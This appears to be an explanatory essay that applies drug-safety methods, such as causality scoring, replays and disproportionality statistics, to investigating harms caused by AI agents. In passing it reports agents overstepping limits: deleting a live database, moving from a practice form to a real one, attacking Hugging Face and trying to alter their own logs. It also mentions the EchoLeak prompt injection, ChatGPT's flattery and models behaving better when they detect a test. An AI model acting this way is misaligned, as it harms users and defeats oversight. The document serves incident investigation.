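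Everyday reports rarely contain enough detail to score well. In *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026) scored 1,562 drug-event pairs from 215 FDA reports from early 2025. Human assessors rated 867 pairs doubtful, 685 possible, 10 probable and none definite. No pair scored a point for rechallenge, and only 16 scored one for recovery after stopping the drug. Treatment dates were usually missing. The pairs aren't independent, since a single report supplied 371 of them.

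Lopez and colleagues tested whether AI agents could help with this work. The agents gathered the evidence, and a junior assessor turned it into scores. The resulting category matched the human reference in 79% of pairs. Agreement was weakest on alternative causes, to which the woman's score was also most sensitive.

Regulators don't normally rely on one case. UMC's *Clinical assessment* says a signal typically needs several cases, which UMC staff judge together using criteria that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965. These include how consistent the link is across settings and whether larger doses do more harm. Twelve cases in which the drug is only a possible cause can be persuasive together if the patients differ in everything except the drug. If all twelve also took paracetamol, the extra cases add much less, because paracetamol could be the cause.

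### A deleted customer database

Suppose a furniture shop is moving to new software, and one evening its IT contractor tells an AI agent to clear out the old customer data, meaning a test copy. The next morning the shop's website has no record of its 40,000 customers because the live database is gone. The database was called "customers_2019", after the year the shop set it up. The latest backup is four days old. A routine clean-up script also ran that night.

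Investigators first need to know whether the agent deleted anything. The timing is consistent with either the agent or the script being responsible, much as the woman's jaundice was consistent with either of her medicines. But the database log shows a deletion command at 2.14 a.m., after the script had finished. If the agent had its own account, that entry is nearly conclusive. If the contractor had lent it his password, the log contains only his name, and investigators have to compare the time with the agent's record of its actions. Medicine rarely has such direct evidence, because no record shows when a tablet injured a liver.

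It is harder to establish why the agent did it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted methods from aviation and other industries that treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. Their framework has three groups:

- system factors, which come from the agent's training and design and are the same in every use
- contextual factors, which are the task, tools and information in one particular use
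- cognitive errors, which are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly

Ezell and colleagues stress that the last term doesn't imply a human-like mind. For the shop, the framework suggests at least six possible causes.

| Possible cause | Group | Evidence needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recent update made the model readier to delete things without asking | System | Record of changes; access to both versions | Developer |
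| The deployer's software should have demanded confirmation but didn't recognise this command | System | The software's code and log | Deployer |
| "Old customer data" was ambiguous | Contextual | The contractor's instruction | Contractor and deployer |
| The agent had permission to delete live data | Contextual | Account settings | Shop |
| An attacker had hidden instructions in a customer record | Contextual | Everything the agent read | Deployer; possibly the shop's backup |
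| The agent treated "2019" as a sign that the data were out of date | Cognitive | The agent's written reasoning and actions | Developer or deployer |

Several of these can be true together, and each party can fix a different one. The shop can remove the agent's permission to delete live data before the investigation is finished. The last row needs particular care. If the agent wrote that the 2019 data looked obsolete, that is useful evidence, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what produced its behaviour.

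Ezell and colleagues would put only part of this evidence in the incident report: the exact model and system version, the tools, and a log without personal details. Developers and deployers would keep the full logs, the record of changes, and the state of each tool before, during and after the run, and give them to investigators on request. Investigators would still lack the evidence that users hold. For example, a browser agent's log may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's terms in an earlier session.

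EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, shows how little outsiders can establish without these records. A malicious email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. From the public information, Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and obeyed anyway.

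Even full access may not be enough to identify the cause. After an April 2025 update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem together.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework only to EchoLeak and don't test whether two investigators would reach the same conclusion about an incident. Naranjo's results suggest this is worth testing, since even trained assessors disagreed widely until they used the same questions. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's form initially requires little more than a description of what went wrong and the likely cause, and such open-ended questions may produce uninformative answers unless an investigation follows.

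### Running the agent again

A rechallenge is much safer with an agent than with a patient. Investigators can run an agent hundreds of times on a copy of the shop's database without hurting anyone, provided that the copy is properly sealed off. (In the visa-form case, the model moved from a broken practice form to the real one.)

Suppose investigators restore the backup, give the same agent the same instruction 200 times, and count the runs in which it deletes the live database. They then repeat the set of 200 runs, changing one thing each time. Balendran and colleagues proposed this kind of component testing for medical AI.

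| Change | Deletions in 200 runs | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 7% | 4% to 11% |
| Database renamed "customers_live" | 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% to 3% |
| Previous version of the model | 13 | 6.5% | 4% to 11% |
| Confirmation required before any deletion | 0 | 0% | 0% to 2% |

The database's name clearly made a difference. The model update seems to have made little, although 200 runs could miss a small effect.

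The 7% is the probability that a run under these conditions deletes the live database, not the probability that the agent deleted it on the night in question. If the database log shows the agent's command, the agent was responsible even if no replay reproduces the deletion. Clean replays, like clean test runs before release, prove little because an agent that fails once in 1,000 runs has about an 82% chance of getting through 200 without failing.

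Without a log, the agent's failure rate helps only if investigators compare it with the rates for other possible causes. Suppose the clean-up script wipes the wrong database on one night in 1,000. The odds that the agent, rather than the script, caused the harm are then about 0.07 to 0.001, or 70 to 1. If the agent's rate were also one in 1,000, the odds would be even.

The renaming test has a similar limit. A clearer name cut the deletions from 14 to 1, so it would probably have prevented about 13 of every 14, assuming it never causes deletions itself. Nobody can tell whether the shop's deletion is one it would have prevented.

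Replays also vary because language models normally generate text partly at random. Ezell and colleagues therefore want reports to include the settings that control how random the output is, such as the "temperature". Lopez and colleagues set the temperature to zero in their own agents to make the results more repeatable.

A larger difficulty is that a recording covers only the path the agent took the first time. If the agent opens a different file in the fifth replay, there may be no recorded response to give it. Investigators can solve this by restoring the shop's database, but they can't restore another company's website to the way it was that night. They can get around the problem by starting the replay partway through, using the logged text up to that point. Suppose the agent deletes the database in 8% of runs that start just before it wrote that "customers_2019" was an old copy, and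 in 85% of runs that start just after. Then the run almost certainly went wrong at that sentence. Investigators can't get this kind of detail in a drug case.

Replaying the incident requires the original model. If the developer has retired it, investigators depend on the developer having kept a working copy. An open-weight model is easier to preserve because anyone can store it. A model may also behave better if it detects that the replay is a test, so a low failure rate is weaker evidence than a high one.

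Stopping the agent, the equivalent of a dechallenge, can't show what caused a single deletion, but it can help identify the cause of repeated harms. If complaints about wrong final demands end when the accounting service switches off automatic sending, the agent is more likely to be the cause. The service can then use replays to check whether the errors return. It shouldn't switch automatic sending back on just to find out, because real customers would receive the letters.

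### Keeping the evidence

Even a mandatory investigation, which GovAI wants for the most serious events, would achieve little if the logs had been deleted. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage entirely. The furniture shop noticed its loss the next morning, so a 30-day log would be enough. But a 30-day log could easily have been deleted by the time the plumber's customer learned of her supposed debt.

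Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep logs for a default period and extend it when someone needs to investigate. They suggest a longer default for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions, which would presumably include chasing debts. The longer default matters more here than the extensions, because nobody can ask for an extension before noticing the harm.

Storing logs for longer increases the risk to privacy. The invoice agent's full log contains the firm's bank statement and its customers' names, and Sidhu and colleagues note that replacing names with codes doesn't reliably prevent attackers from identifying people. A reasonable compromise would be to delete the full text after a few months and keep a short list of the agent's actions for longer. An investigator could tell from the list that the agent sent the demand to the wrong customer, though probably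 not why.

Investigators also need to find the right log. OpenAI's users can attach a conversation number to a complaint so that the company's staff can find the record. For actions on other people's systems, the simplest measure is to give each agent its own account, so that its commands aren't logged under the contractor's name. Neither measure will identify an agent that takes someone else's password. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to alter the records of their actions, so an agent shouldn't be able to edit its own log.

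### When several agents act together

Suppose instead that the contractor's agent passes the deletion to the database company's agent. The first agent writes "remove the archived customer set", and the second chooses "customers_2019". Each company may find nothing obviously wrong in its own log, because the first agent deleted nothing and the second followed an instruction. To reconstruct the event, investigators need both logs and a task number that stays with the job as it moves between agents. Sidhu and colleagues warn that existing agents' memory systems may not support this kind of tracing.

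If the person filing a drug report suspects that two medicines interacted, the EMA counts both as suspect and the report lists both. A report on the shop's database should likewise name both agents, even if one of the companies objects.

Investigators can then use replays to test the combination. Suppose the pair deletes the live database in 12% of runs, but in only 1% when investigators either replace the second agent with another company's or rewrite the first agent's message to name the test copy. Either company could then have prevented most of the deletions, so it would be misleading to call only one agent the cause. The test requires both companies to provide their agents, and each may prefer that investigators examine the other's.

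Replay also becomes impractical with large groups of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Investigators could remove any one agent and see no change, because another might well have posted the same idea on the message board.

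## Statistics for finding a signal in reports

Restoring a shop's database and running an agent 200 times takes days, so investigators can do it for only a few of the reports they receive. Drug regulators have the same problem and use statistics to choose which combinations of drug and harm a person should examine first. They usually look for disproportionality, which means that a harm makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. Analysts can do this without knowing how many people use each drug, so they can screen every drug in the database at once. This would also help people who monitor agents, because outsiders rarely know how much anyone uses an agent.

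### The two-by-two table

The analyst sorts every report in the database into one of four cells.

| | Reports of the harm in question | Reports of other harms |
|---|---|---|
| The product in question | a | b |
| All other products | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the harm's share of this product's reports divided by its share of everyone else's:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

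The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, so it is (a / b) ÷ (c / d). It nearly equals the ratio of shares when the harm is a small part of all reports.

The information component (IC), which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre developed for VigiBase, compares the number of reports with the number one would expect if the product and the harm had nothing to do with each other. If the database holds N reports, the expected number E is (a + b) × (a + c) / N, and

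IC = log₂ [(a + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)]

An IC of 0 means that there are as many reports as expected. Each additional point means a doubling.

A classic example is the antibiotic rifabutin, which can cause uveitis, an inflammation inside the eye. In Britain's Yellow Card data, uveitis made up 75% of the reports on rifabutin and 0.13% of the reports on other drugs. The table compares this with an invented case in which users of agent A complain that it deleted data without being asked.

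| | Rifabutin and uveitis | Agent A and unrequested deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of this product's reports | 41 of 55 | 12 of 300 |
| Share of other products' reports | 754 of 592,712 | 40 of 5,000 |
| PRR | 586 | 5 |
| ROR | about 2,300 | 5.2 |
| IC | 6.2 | 1.9 |

Anyone who read the 55 rifabutin reports would have noticed the pattern without a formula. The statistics are more useful for cases like agent A, where 288 of the 300 reports are about something else.

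### Shrinkage

The IC formula adds 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage. It affects small counts far more than large ones. Suppose a database has one report of a harm where 0.01 were expected. The raw ratio is 100, but a single report could easily be a coincidence or a typing error. The adjustment reduces the ratio to 1.5 / 0.51, or about 3. If there were 100 reports where one was expected, the raw ratio would also be 100, but the adjusted ratio would still be 67.

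The FDA's empirical Bayes method uses the whole database to determine how much to shrink each ratio of observed to expected reports. The software calculates this ratio for every pair of drug and harm. Most ratios are unremarkable and a few are very large, and the software uses this spread to estimate how plausible a large ratio is before considering a particular pair. It then combines that estimate with the pair's own count, so a ratio based on two reports moves close to the typical ratio, while one based on 200 barely changes. The result is the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM). The true ratio has only a 5% probability of falling below the EBGM's lower limit, EB05, according to documentation from Veeva, which sells drug-safety software.

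*Gender and age variations in neuropsychiatric adverse events of cetirizine and levocetirizine*, a study of two allergy drugs, notes that shrinkage methods produce fewer false alarms from small samples but may be slower to raise true alarms.

### The usual thresholds

| Measure | Common threshold for a signal | Agent A |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 3 reports, PRR of at least 2, chi-squared of at least 4 | 12 reports, PRR 5, chi-squared about 30 |
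| ROR | At least 3 reports (sometimes 5), lower end of the 95% interval above 1 | Lower end 2.7 |
| IC | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0 | Lower end about 0.9 |
| EBGM | EB05 above 2 | Depends on the rest of the database |

(Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce. A value of 4 corresponds to a probability of about 5%.)

The PRR thresholds come from *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001), which applied them to the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports in Britain and found 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. Doctors already knew about 70% of these reactions, and another 13% were probably due to the patient's disease. The remaining 17%, or about 80, needed further evaluation. A screening body for agents should likewise expect most of its alarms to point to faults that the developer has already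 acknowledged.

EMA's rule is based on the ROR, which the agency calculates separately for five regions of the world. One region is enough to raise an alarm (Candore, Monzon and colleagues, 2021, *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting of Non-Serious Safety Reports to EudraVigilance*). The rule also requires at least five reports, or three if the drug is under additional monitoring, and the harm must be on a list of important medical events. EMA calls the result a "signal of disproportionate reporting" to distinguish it from a signal that a person has assessed.

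Some researchers require several measures to agree. *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists*, a study of a group of heart and blood-pressure drugs, accepted a signal only if all four measures in the table crossed their thresholds. This makes the test stricter, but the four measures aren't independent evidence, because they all use the same counts. If the twelve reports on agent A are misleading, all four measures will be too.

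### The same table with no extra harm

A PRR of 5 doesn't mean that agent A deletes data five times as often as other agents. If agent A had made 200 unrequested deletions and 1% of the people affected had reported them, there would be two reports of deletion. With 288 reports of other problems, deletion would make up 0.7% of agent A's reports, slightly below the 0.8% for other agents.

Suppose a newspaper runs a story about the furniture shop that lost its customer records to agent A. Other owners with missing data realise what happened to them, and 6% report it instead of 1%. The same 200 deletions now lead to 12 reports out of 300, as in the table above.

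General publicity distorts the statistics less. If a story about agent A makes its users twice as likely to report every kind of problem, the two deletion reports become four and the total becomes 580, so the share stays at 0.7%. Suppose the count in each cell is the true number of harms multiplied by a reporting rate for the product and a reporting rate for the type of harm. The ROR is (a × d) / (b × c), and both rates cancel out, which is why disproportionality can work even when most harm goes unreported. But the story about the shop makes people especially likely to report one particular harm for one particular product, and that effect doesn't cancel. The lawsuits over tenofovir had the same effect on reports of bone death. According to Candore and colleagues' description of its criteria, EMA leaves litigation reports out of its routine screening.

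An analyst can check for this by comparing the dates of the deletions with the dates of the reports. If most of the deletions happened long before the story but people reported them just after it, publicity is the more likely explanation. For agents, a log would give the exact date of each deletion.

The PRR also depends on how many reports a product receives for other problems. If the developer fixes half of agent A's other faults, the 288 reports of those faults fall to 144 and deletion rises to 7.7% of the total. The PRR rises from 5 to 9.6, although the agent deletes no more than before. Conversely, an agent that does every kind of harm ten times as often as its rivals can have a PRR of 1 for each kind.

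The ratios may still be a rough guide to risk for some drugs. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) cites a study that found a correlation between disproportionality and the relative risk measured in population studies. But *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* notes that the study used only 15 pairs of drug and harm, all chosen because the link was already well established. The study therefore doesn't justify estimating risk from the PRR of a new, unconfirmed signal.

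### How well the methods work on drugs

Researchers test these methods by applying them to old data and checking the results against known reactions. They measure sensitivity, the share of known reactions that a method flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are known reactions.

The broadest comparison came from PROTECT, a European project that regulators and drug companies ran together. *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases* (Candore, Juhlin et al., 2015) tested 15 sets of rules on 220 products in seven databases, four of which belonged to companies. Achievable performance depended heavily on the thresholds and very little on the choice between the PRR, the ROR and the Bayesian measures. A body that screens agent reports could therefore choose the simplest ratio and concentrate on the thresholds. It would have to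 test them on its own data, because the same rules performed differently in different databases.

EMA has figures on the effect of one threshold. Candore, Monzon and colleagues compared the resulting alarms with the reactions listed on the labels of drugs that the EU authorises centrally.

| Minimum number of reports | Alarms | Known reactions among them | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
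| 3 | 46,309 | 4,577 | 12.3% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 30,483 | 4,143 | 11.2% | 13.6% |

Raising the minimum number of reports from three to five removed 37% of the false alarms and lost fewer than 10% of the known reactions. EMA's guideline recommends raising the minimum rather than requiring a higher ratio, which would exclude real reactions that increase the risk only modestly.

Sensitivity was only 11% mostly because 81% of the reactions listed on labels had never appeared in a spontaneous report to EudraVigilance, so no analysis of reports could have found them. Labels list many reactions that companies found in trials. The ROR flagged about 59% of the listed reactions that had been reported. The system is meant to find reactions identified or confirmed after approval, and for those, sensitivity was about 26% but precision was only 4%.

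Some of the false alarms could also be real reactions that nobody has confirmed, because an alarm counts as false here if the reaction isn't on the label. This probably doesn't affect the results much, since two assessors read 40 of the most extreme false alarms and found none worth pursuing.

Speed matters as much as accuracy in detecting a signal. The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) checked when a PRR rule would first have flagged each of 405 important reactions that companies had added to drug labels between September 2003 and March 2007.

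| Result | Reactions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics flagged it before other methods did | 217 | 54% |
| Statistics flagged it later | 79 | 20% |
| Statistics didn't flag it during the study | 109 | 27% |

For the 217 reactions in the top row, the statistics raised an alarm an average of 2.45 years earlier. Staff would have had to assess 1,561 alarms, or about seven for each reaction they could have caught earlier. That seems worth the effort for a drug that injures livers. But an alarm only gives staff a reason to investigate, so the warning would not necessarily have reached patients two and a half years sooner. The study concludes that regulators should add statistics to their other methods rather than replace those methods, as the bottom two rows suggest.

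Methods score lower on tests that include false pairs. OMOP, an American research partnership, compiled a reference set of 165 true and 234 false pairs of drug and harm, covering heart attacks, stomach and gut bleeding, and acute kidney and liver injury, according to *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*. Researchers often score methods on such a set by the "area under the curve", which is the probability that a randomly chosen true pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. In *Combining a Pharmacological Network Model with a Bayesian Signal Detection Algorithm*, which used 158 of the OMOP pairs and FDA reports from 2004 to 2009, the IC scored 0.62 and the EBGM 0.60. This is a hard test because heart attacks and gut bleeding are common without any drug. *A method to combine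 signals from spontaneous reporting systems* got 0.76 from reports alone and 0.82 after adding a large set of health records. This suggests that adding a second source of data helps more than refining the ratio.

All these tests may mislead because they use reactions that doctors already knew about. Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014) argue in *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* that once a reaction is public, doctors may report it more often or prescribe differently, so old data don't show how well a method would detect a new reaction. They built an alternative from the FDA's 2013 label changes, recording the month of each change so that researchers can use only the reports that arrived before it. The work was slow, and 975 label changes yielded only 62 usable true pairs.

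No one appears to have measured any of this for agents. A developer's dated notes on the faults it has fixed could take the place of label changes, and a screening body could then check which faults the reports would have revealed before the developer found them. Without such a test, the body would have to choose its thresholds without knowing how well they detect faults.

The PROTECT comparison also found that precision fell over a drug's lifetime with every method it used. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* attributes this to wider and more varied use and to the build-up of background reports. Precision might fall faster for agents, since people find new uses for them every week.

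### Choosing what to compare an agent with

Every ratio above depends on which products are in the bottom row of the table. Suppose agent A is a coding agent, which handles files constantly, and most of the other agents in the database write emails. Of the 5,000 reports on other agents, 600 concern coding agents, and 30 of those 600 are about deletion. Deletion accounts for 5% of the reports on these other coding agents, against 4% for agent A. If agent A is compared only with them, its PRR falls from 5 to 0.8, which is no longer a signal.

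The pilot study *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* tried the same idea with drugs by comparing each one with others in the same area of medicine. EMA's guideline also reports that splitting a large database by age or region improves sensitivity and precision, but that small databases may not benefit. A new collection of agent reports would be small for years, and many general-purpose agents don't belong to one area of work.

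A fault that every agent shares is harder to detect. Many deployers build on the same few models. If an update makes one of those models more likely to delete things, deletion could rise to 4% of the reports on agent A and 4% of the reports on all other agents. The PRR would then be 1, even though deletions had become five times as common. Drugs rarely have this problem because a change at one company's factory doesn't alter its competitors' tablets.

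The analyst can avoid this problem by grouping reports by model instead of by deployer, if the reports name the model. If most agents run on one model, though, few reports are left to compare it with. The analyst can also compare deletion reports as a share of all reports this month with the same share last year. EMA's guideline discusses such comparisons over time for manufacturing faults and new patterns of misuse, but it says that researchers have done little to test how well they work. A news story could also raise the share for every agent at once.

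Similarly, many reports of a harm from one product can hide a signal of the same harm from another, which pharmacologists call masking. Suppose a well-known bug in agent B leads to 400 more deletion reports. Deletions then account for 440 of the 5,400 reports on agents other than A, or 8%. Agent A's PRR drops from 5 to 0.5, although nothing about agent A or its reports has changed.

Qi and colleagues measured masking in the FDA's data on bone death. As negative controls, they chose 34 drugs that they didn't expect to cause bone death. The RORs for these drugs should have been near 1, but the median was 0.16. It rose to 0.38 when the researchers removed the reports on certain bone drugs and the HIV drugs involved in lawsuits, and to 0.44 when they also removed steroids. A drug that tripled the risk of bone death could have looked harmless in the full data. This is an extreme case, and *Age-stratified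 safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* cites a general finding that serious masking is uncommon in large databases and mostly affects rarely reported harms. Serious masking would probably be more common with agents, because a few products have so much of the market. It is easy to correct, since an analyst can remove agent B's reports and calculate the ratio again.

### Splitting the counts

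Frequent updates divide the reports on one agent among many versions. If the 300 reports on agent A are split equally among six versions and each version has two reports of deletion, the PRR is still 5 for every version, but no version has the three reports of deletion that the usual rules require. The analyst can combine the versions, but then reports on the five older versions dilute the signal of a fault that exists only in the newest.

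Unsettled categories also hide signals. If a clerk files the twelve reports under "deleted files", "lost data", "overwritten records" and "database reset", each heading may fall below the minimum. EMA's guideline suggests combining two terms when a typical reporter couldn't choose between them without a specialist's help. That rule would work well for agents, but the combinations should be fixed in advance, because an analyst who regroups the reports after seeing them can usually find some grouping that produces an alarm.

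Making many comparisons also produces false alarms by chance. With 200 agents and 50 types of harm, there are 10,000 pairs to check. Even if no agent were worse than another, the lower end of a 95% interval would be above 1 for up to 2.5% of them, or 250 pairs. Requiring several reports per pair removes many of these. The standard method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of comparisons, so each pair has to meet a far stricter test.

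Checking repeatedly produces more false alarms, because each check is another chance for a coincidence to cross the threshold. A 2007 law required the FDA to screen its database every two weeks, and Congress removed the fixed interval in 2016. A drug regulator can tolerate some extra false alarms because a person reviews each one. If an accounting service's software switched off automatic final demands whenever a ratio crossed a threshold, the service would need a test that stays valid however often the software checks the data.

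### Fake and automated reports

Ten fake complaints would be enough to create a false signal against agent A. With 2 deletion reports out of 290, the agent raises no concern. If a competitor then submits ten invented deletion reports, the count is again 12 out of 300, with a PRR of 5.

Hiding a real problem takes more fake reports but isn't difficult for anyone with a language model. Suppose the 12 deletion reports are genuine, and the developer or a fan submits 1,200 trivial complaints about agent A's tone of voice. Deletion then accounts for only 12 of agent A's 1,500 reports, or 0.8%, and the PRR falls to 1. A regulator that watched only for suspicious accusations would miss this, since the fake reports look like ordinary complaints.

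Random junk reports do much less damage than targeted fakes. Candore and colleagues at the EMA tested the effect of random reports incidentally, while studying what happened when the EU began to require reports of non-serious reactions. Adding those reports increased the number of alarms by 5.5%. To find out how much of the increase was due to volume alone, they shuffled the same reports so that drugs and reactions no longer belonged together. The shuffled reports still raised the number of alarms by 4.4%, but precision fell only from 13.6% to 13.5%.

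Automated reporting done in good faith can also distort the table. If agent A's developer builds software that files a report after every unrequested deletion, while other developers wait for customers to complain, agent A will look worst because its developer is the most careful about reporting. Analysts should compare automatic reports only with other automatic reports, and human reports only with other human reports. Requiring a run number on each report would stop most outsiders from inventing cases, but it would not stop a dishonest deployer from doing so.

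### Testing whether some people are harmed more

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) test whether some group of people is over-represented among the reports on a single system. (Dai also led the later proposal for aggregated individual reporting.) Because the test doesn't compare one product with another, it can work even when every agent on the market has the same fault.

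Suppose the accounting service finds from its records that customers named Nguyen or Patel are 4% of the people who receive the invoice agent's letters. If the agent makes mistakes equally often for all customers, and all are equally likely to complain, this group should send about 4% of the complaints. The test checks whether the group's share of complaints is more than β times its share of recipients, where the service chooses β. If β is 1.75, the threshold is 7% of complaints.

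Over-representation could also mean that this group complains more readily. Dai and colleagues deal with this by making the assumption explicit. They divide the probability that a member of the group files a report by the probability that a member suffers the harm, and do the same for the whole population. They then assume that the group's figure is at most b times the general one. The over-representation among reports equals the group's relative risk (RR), meaning its risk of harm divided by the average risk, multiplied by its relative readiness to report. So if the over-representation is at least β and the relative readiness is at most b,

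RR ≥ β / b

In the paper's example, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, so the group suffers the harm at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. This calculation requires an estimate of how much the fraction of mistakes people report could differ between groups, but not the fraction itself.

The test also allows the service to check the result after every complaint. In one version, which Dai and colleagues call "betting-style", an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that each new complaint will come from the group. With the figures above and the largest bet the method allows, a complaint from a Nguyen or a Patel multiplies the money by 1.93, and any other complaint multiplies it by 0.93. If the group sends 7% of complaints or less, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, however many complaints arrive. So if the money reaches £20, the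 service can conclude that the group sends more than 7%, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the group really sends 20% of complaints, reaching £20 would typically take about 40 complaints. In the full method, the software adjusts the size of the bet as it goes, and testing more groups raises the target.

Dai and colleagues tried the betting test on American reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set β to 2. The test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Both groups have a raised risk. But the researchers already knew which harm to select, though they suggest that a regulator could have learned this from case studies in early 2021. They also had to estimate each group's size by multiplying the figures for age and sex. The result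 shows that the test can quickly identify who is at risk once somebody suspects a harm, but not that it can discover the harm.

Their other trial used 2019 mortgage data from three large American lenders. No reporting system existed, so they simulated one. They divided about 183,000 rejected applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and defined the harm as being refused despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The table gives the average results of the betting test under two assumptions about who complains.

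| β | Healthy applicants complain most: reports needed | True relative risk of the group flagged | Struggling applicants complain most: reports needed | True relative risk of the group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 1.70 | 403 | 1.65 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1.77 | 718 | 1.68 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 1.82 | 1,688 | 1.71 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 1.98 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

(At a β of 1.8 with healthy applicants complaining most, one of the 100 simulations hadn't finished after 40,000 reports.)

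The test found groups with a higher risk even when most complaints came from people with weak finances. A faster, approximate version did worse. At a β of 1.6, with applicants with weak finances complaining most, it needed only 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of just 1.05. In the table, raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by 11 to 26. Dai and colleagues therefore advise starting with a low β and testing again at higher values, which their method permits.

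The weak point is b, which nobody can estimate from the reports. In the simulation where struggling applicants complained most, one group's readiness to report was 2.7 times the average. With a b of 2.7 and a β of 1.75, the lower bound on relative risk is 0.65, which is no evidence of extra harm. Assuming b is 1.25 may be reasonable when everyone receives the same letter with the same complaints link, but it seems much less safe if a consumer group or lawyer is encouraging some of them to complain. Missed harm is harder to spot than a false alarm, because a group whose members rarely complain, perhaps because they don't read English well, could suffer twice as many mistakes and never trigger the test.

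The same mathematics works when the groups are versions of an agent instead of groups of people. If version 4 of the invoice agent sent 20% of the letters and drew 50% of the complaints, its over-representation would be 2.5, and the formula would give a lower bound on its relative risk. The recipients don't know which version wrote to them, so their readiness to complain should hardly differ between versions, and b could be close to 1. This makes the method a better test of a suspect update than a PRR, but outsiders can't use it unless the service discloses how many letters each version sent.

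## Measuring how often harm occurs

Ratios of reports can't show how often a product does harm, and they work worst when the harm is already common. The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004, is the standard example. In studies of people who took this type of painkiller, about 8 to 12 in every 1,000 had a heart attack each year without rofecoxib. If the drug doubled that rate, a doctor with 50 patients on it would see about one heart attack a year instead of one every two years, a difference very few doctors would notice.

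Reports also came late. According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, the first report attributing an acute heart attack to rofecoxib reached the WHO's database at the end of 2003. The statistics crossed the alarm threshold a year later, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. The database eventually held 2,422 such reports, and 93% of those heart attacks had happened before the withdrawal. The study's search terms don't include plain "myocardial infarction", so it may have missed some early reports. Even prompt reports would not have shown whether rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks, because tens of thousands of users would have had them anyway. Answering that question required counting heart attacks in groups of known size.

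### From the VIGOR trial to the withdrawal

A trial called VIGOR, whose results reached the FDA in June 2000, measured heart attack risk almost as a by-product. It gave 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen, to see which harmed the stomach less. Twenty patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. Each group contributed about 2,700 person-years (one person followed for one year is one person-year), so the relative risk, the rofecoxib group's rate divided by the naproxen group's, was 5, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20.

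VIGOR had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The published article presented the result as a benefit of naproxen. It also left out three of the twenty heart attacks, as three of the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), later disclosed in *Expression of Concern*. At least two of the article's authors had known about the three cases four and a half months before publication. The omission lowered the relative risk only from 5 to 4.25, but it supported a misleading distinction between patients who needed aspirin for their hearts and those who didn't.

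In *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), Graham, Campen and colleagues tested both explanations on the records of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health-care organisation. Among 1.4 million people who had filled a prescription for this type of painkiller, they found 8,143 who had had a heart attack or sudden cardiac death. They matched each with up to four others of the same age, sex and region. The odds of either event were 1.6 times as high for people on rofecoxib as for people on a similar drug, celecoxib. At high doses of rofecoxib they were 3.6 times as high, though only 10 cases and 8 controls were taking such doses. Naproxen gave no protection compared with having stopped these painkillers.

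A placebo-controlled trial had settled the question by the time this study appeared. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, by Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, reports on 2,586 people who took rofecoxib or a placebo to test whether the drug prevented bowel polyps. There were 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92. The difference appeared only after 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. Its label had carried a warning about heart attacks and strokes since April 2002.

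Graham and colleagues also estimated how many Americans the drug had harmed. The calculation is:

extra cases = person-years of use × background rate × (relative risk − 1)

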